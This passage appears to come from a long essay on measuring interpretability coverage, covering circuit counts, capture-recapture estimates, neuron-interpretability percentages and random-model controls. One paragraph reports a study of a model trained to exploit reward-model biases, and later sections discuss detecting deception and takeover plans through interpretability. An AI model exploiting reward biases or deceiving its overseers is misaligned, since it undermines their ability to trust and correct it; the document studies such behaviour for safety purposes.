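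Copying follows the same rule whatever the words are, so there was little reason to expect separate mechanisms. The agreement task gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 94–99%, although in one model circuits kept a significant advantage of 1.9 points on their own band. These experiments show that comparing edges can produce false alarms, but not how common they are on tasks where the model might have several ways to reach an answer.

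### Several mechanisms inside one task

Changing the form of the prompt, not just its words, gives different results. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each John and Mary prompt and found that the circuits cluster into prompt families. These families depend mainly on whether the giver is named first or second in GPT-2 small, and mainly on the wording in Pythia.

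*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that Franco and colleagues did not run transfer tests between the families, so the families might be another case of phantom specialization. But Franco and colleagues also found that one name mover head in GPT-2 small receives different signals in the two name orders, even though it performs the same function in both. A transfer test that only keeps or removes edges could miss this difference, because the head is in both circuits.

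Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did run transfer tests. They began by showing that a search can merge two mechanisms without any warning in the score. One of their tasks was addition. The other was entity binding, in which a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using each task alone and then an equal mixture of the two:

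| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| The mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each failed on the other task's prompts, but a mixture of both tasks' prompts produced a single circuit that did well on both. Of that circuit's edges, 28% were also in both separate circuits, 15% in only the addition circuit, 55% in only the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. An auditor who saw only the mixed circuit's high scores would count one mechanism where there are probably two.

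They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote several variants of each task, for example with three people instead of two, and tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than chance could explain.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
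|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Sequence completion is a copying task much like the one the Darmstadt team used, and here too every pair transferred in both directions, so the two studies agree about copying. Their different conclusions probably come largely from the other tasks and from a stricter rule for failure, under which the asymmetry in the largest Pythia model might well have counted as a failure.

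The totals should be interpreted with care because entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. The number of mechanisms they imply also depends on how an auditor treats one-way transfer. If two circuits must each transfer to the other's questions to count as the same, 93 pairs are different, compared with only 7 if transfer in one direction is enough. Rai and colleagues note that one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that two distinct mechanisms partly overlap. Some failures to transfer were severe. In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

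Structural overlap would have predicted these results poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method scores every edge on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores, and finds one circuit per cluster. They compared these circuits with circuits from random groups of prompts. When they mixed prompts from the John and Mary task with sequence completion prompts in GPT-2 small, every cluster contained prompts from only one task.

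However, the number of clusters isn't a count of mechanisms. The method split those two tasks into seven clusters, three of them for sequence completion, even though circuits for all the variants of that task transfer to one another in GPT-2 small. Within single tasks, the method was most useful for the seven pairs of variants whose circuits didn't transfer in either direction. In all seven, it put most prompts from the two variants into different clusters, and in four, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. For pairs in which at least one circuit transferred, it wasn't consistently better than random grouping. The researchers present the clusters as hypotheses, which an auditor could test by checking whether the clusters' circuits transfer to one another and merging the clusters whose circuits do.

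### One set of components under many task names

A count can also be too high because the same components are listed under several names. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic, the John and Mary task and school science questions. For each prompt, they took the 10% of attention heads and MLP layers with the highest EAP-IG scores. A task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of its prompts.

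Circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, whereas two random sets that each contained a tenth of the components would score about 0.05. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of task. Circuits found for the same task with EAP-IG and with RelP had an overlap of only 0.23.

Li and Subramani also ablated the circuits, because overlap alone doesn't show that they do the same thing. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 points, and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 50 points on average, the specificity gap is 20 points. The measured gap, averaged over tasks and models, was 0.7 points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP, so ablating a different task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much as ablating the task's own.

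In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits: 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. The model may need these 17 components for almost any task. Earlier researchers found that two tasks in GPT-2 medium share 78% of their attention heads and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that components can also be shared because every task needs them.

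Counting only the components unique to each circuit solved the problem for addition but not for the other five tasks. Ablating the components unique to the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For each of the remaining tasks, ablating the unique components hurt performance elsewhere about as much as on the task itself, or more.

Circuits made of neurons, by contrast, were specific to their tasks, with a specificity gap of 29.4 points under EAP-IG. But for a typical combination of model and task, the task's circuit covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a single prompt, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP layers. Circuits made of learned features, tested in one model, behaved much like the neuron circuits.

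The six tasks don't necessarily use one mechanism. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and different tasks can use different ones, so a shared layer is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A difference in edges is also weak evidence that the mechanisms differ.

### A formal definition of equivalent interpretations

So far, "the same mechanism" has meant that two circuits pass each other's tests. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers a more general definition. An interpretation is a simplified description of how a network computes its answers, and an implementation is any version of the network that fits that description. Two interpretations are equivalent if their sets of implementations are equivalent.

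To allow for small differences, they measure how far apart the two sets of implementations are. For each implementation in either set, they find the distance to the nearest one in the other set. The largest of these distances, called the Hausdorff distance, is the distance between the interpretations. If the implementations were points on a line, with one set at 1, 2 and 3 and the other at 1, 2 and 7, the distance would be 4, because the point at 7 is 4 away from the nearest point in the other set. The interpretations count as approximately equivalent if the distance is below a chosen limit, ε.

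Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a procedure called Congruity:

1. Take two models and make a variant of each by changing components outside its circuit.
2. Check whether the first model's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second model. Closeness here means how well a linear formula can convert one set of activations into the other.
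3. Do the same starting from the second model.
4. Repeat many times. If a model's own variant is closer in every comparison, the score is 0. If it is closer in half of them, the models can't be told apart and the score is 1. At three-quarters, the score is 0.5.

They tested the procedure on networks they had built to check whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10. Each network used one of six known algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. On the John and Mary task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

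Models in one family also share training data and a tokenizer, which could make their activations similar even if they use different algorithms. The results on the hand-built networks are therefore better evidence for the procedure. The definition makes the counting rule explicit, but people still have to choose that rule. Even for the hand-built networks, someone has to decide whether 0.43 means one algorithm or two, and which ways of matching a network's parts to a description are allowed. If every way is allowed, a description with no information about the inner workings fits any circuit with the right outputs.

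### Estimating how many circuits both runs missed

The way circuits are matched also affects estimates of how many remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch have tags. This is called capture-recapture, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software. The simplest formula is

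estimated total = (number in first catch × number in second catch) / number in both

Suppose that the auditor in the invented audit runs the whole search again and finds 110 circuits.

| How the auditor matches circuits | Found in both runs | Estimated total | Not yet found |
|---|---|---|---|
| By structure | 60 | 120 × 110 / 60 = 220 | 50 |
| By function | 100 | 120 × 110 / 100 = 132 | 2 |

If 60 of the 110 circuits in the second run were already on the first list, the first run seems to have found about 55% of all the circuits. It found 120, so the estimated total is 220. Depending on the matching rule, the same two runs suggest either that many circuits remain to be found or that the search is almost complete. A standard correction for small samples changes the estimate of 220 to 219 and leaves the other rule's estimate of 132 unchanged, so the choice of formula hardly matters here.

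The estimate of 132 assumes that no two circuits on the same list do the same thing. An auditor who matches circuits by function between runs should also merge circuits with the same function within each run. If merging reduced the lists to 80 and 75 circuits, with 70 in both, the estimate would be 80 × 75 / 70, or about 86.

Capture-recapture also assumes that:

- both runs sample the same fixed population;
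- every circuit has the same chance of being found;
- finding a circuit in one run doesn't affect the chance of finding it in the other;
- the auditor can recognise a circuit that was found before.

Circuit discovery fits none of these assumptions well. Some circuits are much easier to find than others, so a method that misses a circuit once will tend to miss it again. Suppose a model has 300 circuits, and each run has a 90% chance of finding each of 100 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 200 hard ones. On average, a run finds 90 + 20 = 110 circuits, and two runs have 81 + 2 = 83 in common. The formula gives 110 × 110 / 83, or about 146, less than half the true number. Circuits that the method can never find don't affect the estimate.

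A search that penalises overlap with earlier circuits, like the one Chen and colleagues used, causes the opposite error. It makes matches rarer, so the estimate is too high. If there are no matches, the formula gives no estimate.

The assumption of a fixed population is the hardest to defend. Which structures count as circuits depends partly on the search's settings, and idle edges alone could mean that far more than 220 structures would pass. The estimate is better understood as the number of circuits this method would eventually return if the auditor kept repeating it.

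Using a different discovery method for the second run would make the two runs more independent. But the auditor would then have to match circuits by function, because two methods can return very different structures for the same task, as Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG and RelP.

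## Working out what a coverage percentage is a percentage of

Nobody knows how many circuits a language model contains, so an auditor can't report what share of them a search has found. The 72% in the invented audit avoids this problem because its denominator is a list of 500 behaviours that the auditor wrote down. In general, coverage is the weighted share of the items on a list that pass a stated test:

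coverage = total weight of the items that pass / total weight of all the items

In the audit, 360 of the 500 behaviours (72%) met the pass mark of 80% faithfulness, with every behaviour weighted equally. Changing the list of behaviours, the weights or the pass mark could change the percentage for the same model.

### The list

Someone who sees a percentage of 500 items may wonder whether 500 is enough. It usually is. Suppose the auditor drew the 500 at random from a log of everything that users had asked the model to do. The 95% margin of error for a share p of n items is

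1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.72 and n = 500, this is 3.9 percentage points, so the coverage of the whole log is probably between 68% and 76%.

Near-duplicates can matter much more. Suppose 250 of the 360 explained entries are variations on a few tasks, such as translating a recipe into French and translating a menu into French, and that merging them leaves 10 behaviours. Coverage drops to 46%, a change more than six times the margin of error. Duplicates among the unexplained entries have the opposite effect:

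| Entries merged | Explained | On the list | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 500 | 72% |
| 250 explained entries into 10 | 120 | 260 | 46% |
| 100 unexplained entries into 5 | 360 | 405 | 89% |
| Both | 120 | 165 | 73% |

After both merges, the figure is coincidentally close to its original value. An auditor can unintentionally inflate coverage by writing many versions of the tasks that the method handles well.

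Duplicates also make the margin of error look smaller than it is. If the 500 entries came from 100 templates with five prompts each, and prompts from the same template always passed or failed together, the auditor would have only 100 independent results, and the margin would be about 9 points.

The margin of error doesn't account for behaviours that are missing from the log. If ordinary users wrote nearly all of the entries, the log may contain hardly any attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and drawing a larger sample from it would not change that.

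### Weights and the pass mark

Merging duplicates isn't always right. If half of all requests really are for French translations, then 250 such entries in a list of 500 reflect how people use the model. Whether they should count 250 times or 10 depends on what the reader wants to know, and weights make that choice explicit. Here is one way to divide the 500 behaviours, with equal weights for the behaviours within each group:

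| Group | Behaviours | Explained | Weight by use | Weight by possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 100 | 95 | 90% | 10% |
| Occasional | 300 | 235 | 9% | 10% |
| Rare but dangerous | 100 | 30 | 1% | 80% |
| Coverage | | 72% if all count equally | 93% | 41% |

The 93% would interest a company that wants to know how much of its model's everyday use it can explain. A safety auditor should care more about the 41%, even though its weights are guesses about harm, whereas those behind the 93% come from a log of use.

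The pass mark can change the result just as much. Suppose 430 of the 500 behaviours have a circuit with at least 70% faithfulness, 360 have one with at least 80%, and 210 have one with at least 90%. Coverage is then 86%, 72% or 42%, depending on the pass mark. A numerical pass mark like this is at least easier for a reader to understand than a researcher's judgement that an explanation is satisfying.

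### Anthropic's quarter of prompts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, and reported "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". That quarter is a share of the prompts the researchers chose to try, with each prompt counted equally, and they judged for themselves whether they had gained insight. They say the share is difficult to quantify precisely, so it is better read as an experienced user's impression of a tool than as a measurement.

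It isn't clear whether the figure would be higher or lower for a random sample of the prompts Haiku normally gets. Researchers might choose prompts that suit their tool, which would raise the figure, or prompts on which the model does something puzzling, which would lower it. Lindsey and colleagues also wanted to explain the interesting part of each computation. On an addition problem, for example, many active features represent only that the text is about numbers, and explaining those doesn't reveal how the model chooses which number to write.

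Succeeding on a quarter of the prompts can also mean explaining less than a quarter of the computation. The paper's case studies are all successes, which the researchers call "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". They add that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If each successful explanation captured a fifth of the computation on its prompt (an invented figure) and the failures captured none, the explanations would cover 5% of the computation on the prompts tried.

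It can be hard to decide when a prompt counts as explained. When Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which then led to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so the two-step route is real. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, and almost every prompt the researchers investigated had several routes working in parallel. An auditor might count the Dallas prompt as explained once the replacement had confirmed the two-step route, or might first want to know how much the direct connection contributes.

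A route can pass a test without even being the main one. In another experiment, the researchers studied a version of the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features that represent the biases changed the answer to "vegetables", but those features had contributed less to the original answer than features that respond to recipes in general.

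A low percentage can also result from the tool's limitations. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it, and they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that their replacement model may lack features for some of the words, or that Haiku may not always plan ahead. The 50% may therefore reflect gaps in the replacement model rather than how often Haiku plans.

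### How much of a graph is unexplained error

An attribution graph accounts for the model's whole output only because of its correction terms, called error nodes. Researchers can't interpret these nodes, but they can measure how much of the graph depends on them. Two common scores are:

- completeness, the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or words in the prompt, with important nodes counting for more;
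- replacement, the share of the influence from prompt to answer that travels only through features.

The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports average completeness of 0.83 and average replacement of 0.53 for simplified graphs of two questions about capitals. So error nodes, which represent the unexplained part of the computation, supplied about 17% of the input, but about 47% of the influence on the answer passed through them.

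The second figure is larger because errors accumulate. If 83% of the input is explained at every step, the share of a route explained all the way is 0.83³, or 57%, after three steps and 47% after four. Either 83% or 53% could serve as a coverage figure for these graphs, but neither measures coverage of Haiku itself. Some of the shortfall may come from features left out to simplify the graphs.

### From 1.7% to 90% of neurons

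Learned features don't give auditors a fixed list to measure coverage against. When Anthropic announced in 2024 that it had found millions of features in its Claude Sonnet model, its researchers said these were only a fraction of the total. According to Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), they had no estimate of the total and didn't know "how we'd know we got all of them". Finding every feature might take more computing power than training the model did.

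Neurons are easier to list. GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the GPT-2 family, has 307,200 of them, and everyone who counts them will get the same number. But many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they have more concepts than neurons, and many researchers turned to learned features instead.

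Nick Cammarata helped to establish this view, but he now argues that it was largely a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, he says he thinks the cat and car neuron detects a V shape, which cats' faces and the fronts of cars share. He argues that other neurons start with one meaning and extend to related ones during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

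The essay gives two percentages that many readers compared. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron whose activation can take either sign has two poles.

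A third figure comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons have one main meaning.

| Coverage | Model | List | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4 gives its own explanation a score of at least 0.8 |
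| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | The project's most generous measure |
| 70% | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning |
| 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job |

The 0.3% comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the 2023 announcement of the earlier project. The announcement reported just over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored 0.8 or more. The 1.7% would be about 5,200 neurons. Changing the pass mark therefore multiplied the coverage by about five for the same list of neurons in the same project.

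### Whether the figures are comparable

A review on the blog thezvi praises Cammarata's work but objects that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The objection is right because the models differ, the items are neurons in one case and poles in the other, and the tests measure different things.

Even counting poles instead of neurons can change the percentage a good deal. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Those neurons could still have two jobs, one when they are positive and another when they are negative.

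Comparing 1.7% with 70% is fairer, since both figures describe GPT-2 XL. Chance can't explain the difference either, because the margin of error on 70% of 500 neurons is about 4 points. But the 2023 project tested whether GPT-4 could write an explanation that accounted for a neuron's behaviour, while the later figure is the share of neurons with one main meaning. A neuron could have one main meaning that GPT-4 failed to identify. OpenAI reported at the time that more capable models wrote better explanations and that GPT-4's were worse than people's, so the 1.7% partly reflects GPT-4's ability to explain neurons.

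Scoring the new descriptions of the 500 neurons with the 2023 procedure would show how much of the rise is real. If 40% of them passed, for instance, better descriptions would account for most of the rise, but if only 3% passed, most of it would be due to the change of test.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has a different objection, which is that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

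Cammarata concedes part of this in the essay. In a long note, he explains that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as "one thing". A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. When he considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, though these samples were small. He doesn't think a single score is very important. He had taken the number out of a draft, but early reviewers felt lost without it, so he put it back.

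Cammarata thinks the more important question is why certain things share a neuron. That is a reasonable reply to a dispute about definitions, but it doesn't make the 90% more useful for comparing two models.

### Replacing "one meaning" with a prediction

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), relies less on anyone's sense of what counts as a single meaning. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. They grouped the occasions on which a neuron fires by what other parts of the network do with its output, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers state that not every neuron has a single meaning.

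They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested and checked whether it predicted the neuron's behaviour. A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In another test, the researchers simulated a neuron's strong activations from the description alone. This recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

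These tests are much better than counting meanings, because a vague description will fail them. But the 95% is easy to misread. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest. In a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950. Fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct, even though its accuracy would be 95%.

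Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output on one occasion, so they also avoided judging it by everything that makes it fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has one meaning when judged by its output, rather than the two unrelated meanings it has when judged by what makes it fire.

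On their measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a percentage of cases, not of neurons, so a neuron that means one thing on one prompt and something unrelated on another isn't counted in the 1% on either prompt. The result therefore doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning.

### Understanding most neurons and few behaviours

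Suppose that researchers really do understand 90% of a model's neurons, and that a particular behaviour depends on 18 of them. If each neuron has a 90% chance of being understood, independently of the others, the chance that researchers understand all 18 is

0.9^18 = 0.15

So they would understand every neuron behind only 15% of such behaviours.

| Share of neurons understood | All 5 in a group | All 12 | All 18 | All 50 |
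|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 1.4% | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 28% | 15% | 0.5% |
| 97% | 86% | 69% | 58% | 22% |
| 99% | 95% | 89% | 83% | 61% |

If each behaviour depends on 18 neurons, researchers would have to understand 99.4% of neurons to understand all 18 for 90% of behaviours. Some behaviours involve many more neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 for a near-perfect circuit for subject-verb agreement. If researchers understood 90% of neurons, about 20 of those 200 would be unexplained.

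The assumption of independence is unrealistic, and it makes a large difference. Suppose 100 behaviours each depend on a separate group of 18 neurons, and researchers don't understand 180 of the 1,800 neurons. Those 180 could make up ten whole groups, leaving 90 behaviours for which researchers understand every neuron, or they could be spread over all 100 groups, leaving none. Understanding 90% of the neurons could therefore mean fully covering anywhere from 0% to 90% of these behaviours. Researchers can't narrow that range without checking which neurons work together.

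Requiring researchers to understand all 18 neurons may also be too strict, since a behaviour might hardly depend on some of them. If understanding any 16 is enough, the chance rises from 15% to 73%. But that is only sensible if the other two are unimportant, and researchers can't assume this about neurons they don't understand. They would have to ablate those two and see how much the behaviour changed.

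Evidence from real models suggests that groups of neurons matter. Yavuz tested groups of 12 neurons for this reason, and Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They also found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is encouraging because it means people can often read a fact even when it is spread over many neurons.

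A larger model may use a smaller share of its neurons but more of them in total. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to hold the rise in their loss, a measure of prediction error, to 2.9% or less. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of active neurons rose about twentyfold because the largest model has far more neurons overall. Someone who looked only at the share would conclude that larger models are simpler, although they have more active neurons to explain.

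The limit of 2.9% comes from the companion paper on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model whose neurons are divided into blocks called experts. In each layer, the model chooses a few experts for each token, and these contain 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of these neurons, or 7.8%, loss rose by 2.9%. The denominator of that 7.8% leaves out the experts that the model didn't choose and one that is always active, so the figure can't be compared directly with Gemma 3's 21.5%.

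Nanda's doubt about completeness extends beyond missing neurons. The Hindustan Times reports that he also worries researchers could understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understood all of it. A neuron that recognises pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Both neurons could still be listed as understood. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, too many for anyone to examine.

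Cammarata answers that neurons get easier to explain as researchers understand more of the network, because each new explanation has to fit its neighbours, much as the letters already in a crossword limit the remaining words. If that is true, the unexplained neurons aren't independent of the explained ones, and the 15% would be too pessimistic. This is a good reason to study neurons together, but we can't use it to estimate how many behaviours researchers can already explain.

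A list of the model's neurons isn't a complete list of its parts either, because it leaves out the attention heads. Researchers could explain 100% of the neurons in GPT-2 small without explaining any of the 26 heads in the John and Mary circuit.

### What policy makers would need to know

Coverage matters for AI policy because many hopes for interpretability depend on it. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, describes some of these hopes in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, his response to Cammarata's essay. He writes that if researchers solved interpretability, they could turn off the parts of a model that cheat or deceive, find out exactly why it behaved strangely, and monitor it for deception during use. He warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about what that implies.

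Different uses of interpretability need different coverage figures. To find out why a model behaved strangely on one occasion, researchers need to explain that behaviour, and it hardly matters how much of the rest of the network they understand. To turn off deception, they need to find every route by which the model can deceive, including any backups. To monitor a model, they need to cover the computations that occur in actual use, with the dangerous ones weighted heavily. A report that 90% of neurons have one main job doesn't provide any of these figures.

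Lindsey and colleagues relate the gaps in their understanding to the idea of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They consider these gaps "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that powerful AI is safe. If they used their methods to look for a problem and found nothing, they say, that should only slightly increase anyone's confidence that the problem is absent, because there is a significant chance that they would have missed it.

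The size of the change depends on the detection rate, which is the chance of finding a dangerous mechanism if the model has one. Suppose that an auditor starts with a 10% belief that the model has such a mechanism, looks for it and finds nothing. If the search never raises false alarms, the auditor's belief should become

0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

where d is the detection rate. With a rate of 90%, the belief falls from 10% to 1.1%. With a rate of 25%, it falls only to 7.7%.

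In the invented audit, the auditor explained only 30 of the 100 rare and dangerous behaviours, so the detection rate is at most 30%. A rate of 30% would leave the belief at 7.2%, and it assumes that the auditor would recognise a dangerous mechanism in every behaviour they had explained. Using the audit's coverage of 72% as the detection rate would wrongly reduce the belief to 3%.

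## Testing the figure against controls and against new behaviour

A coverage percentage or circuit count has to pass two tests to be informative about a model. It has to differ from the figure that the same method gives where there is nothing to find, just as a pregnancy test has to come out negative for people who aren't pregnant. It also has to help predict behaviour that wasn't used to calculate it. The invented audit's 72% describes the prompts on the auditor's list, and the company learns little from it unless it helps predict how the model will behave on other prompts.

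### Features in a network that has learned nothing

A method that detects what a model has learned should find much less in a model with random weights than in a trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

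| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | They used the weights from before training began |
| Re-randomised | They replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each set of weights |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | As above, but they kept the trained numbers that represent each token |
| Noise control | They kept the trained weights, but fed in new random numbers every time a token occurred |

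The researchers trained autoencoders on each version and picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A large language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in various passages were the ones that activate the feature.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. An auditor who counted every well-described feature as explained could therefore have reported much the same coverage for that model whether it was trained or randomised. The gap between trained and randomised scores was wider in the smallest models.

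A random network can score well partly because it still receives the same numbers every time a given word occurs. One feature from an untrained model, for example, responded to the word "papers", a pattern that is easy to describe correctly. The noise control removes this regularity, and its scores fall sharply. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers either preserve structure already in the text or add some of their own. Their experiments with toy data gave some support to both ideas.

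Token entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens, did distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four words has 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. It tended to be lower in the randomised models. Some trained-model features also matched their descriptions despite responding to many words, whereas in the randomised models, features that responded to more words usually had worse descriptions.

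The result therefore casts doubt on the score, but not necessarily on the autoencoders. Heap and colleagues say autoencoders may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, and they cite an earlier study of chess games in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze part of the autoencoder at random values instead of randomising the language model. On a test that used five features at a time to detect a concept, the partly frozen autoencoders scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones.

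Neither study tested individual neurons, so they don't refute Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. But the estimate would be more useful if we also knew the figure for the same model with randomised weights.

A random network is harder to use as a control for circuits. A network that can't do the task gives almost the same result on clean and corrupted prompts, so calculating faithfulness would mean dividing by a very small number. A better control is to keep the trained model and choose a circuit at random.

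### Random circuits in a trained model

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, included this control when they searched for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. More than half of their questions came from MMLU and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. For the corrupted prompt, they kept the answer options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" They scored each circuit with

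score = 1 − min(|b − m| / |b − b′|, 1)

where b is the full model's result, b′ its result on the corrupted prompt, and m the circuit's result. The score is 1 for a perfect match and can't go below 0. Unlike the usual formula, it treats overshooting as an error. If b = 3.5, b′ = −3.5 and m = 4.2, the usual formula gives 110% and this one gives 90%.

In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, random circuits scored about 0.1–0.2 on the exam questions. Their scores were above 0 because a circuit that no longer carries information about the question can still come fairly close to the full model's result by chance. On astronomy questions, the standard search method, EAP-IG, needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model's total, before it beat random circuits of the same size. An auditor without this control might report that a smaller circuit with a score of 0.2 explains a fifth of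 the model's answer, when a random circuit would have scored as well.

Wu and Barez got better results by running the search on the question and nine paraphrases, then keeping whichever of the ten circuits scored highest on the original question. With 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, the selected circuits averaged about 0.6 on MMLU.

Choosing the best of ten circuits raises the score even if all ten are random, so the fair comparison is with the best of ten random circuits. Wu and Barez ran that comparison too. On the astronomy questions, the best random circuit stayed near 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 edges. The score of 0.6 is therefore well above what luck and selection can explain, though the baseline for judging it is 0.2 rather than 0.

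Wu and Barez also tested the complement of each circuit, meaning everything in the model except the circuit. Complements scored about 0.1–0.2 on the exam questions, which they take as evidence that the circuits are necessary. But complements scored about equally low for every search method, including those that found poor circuits, so we can't judge a circuit by its complement's low score. Removing the same number of random edges would be a useful control. If the model then failed just as badly, the circuit's edges would be no more necessary than randomly chosen ones.

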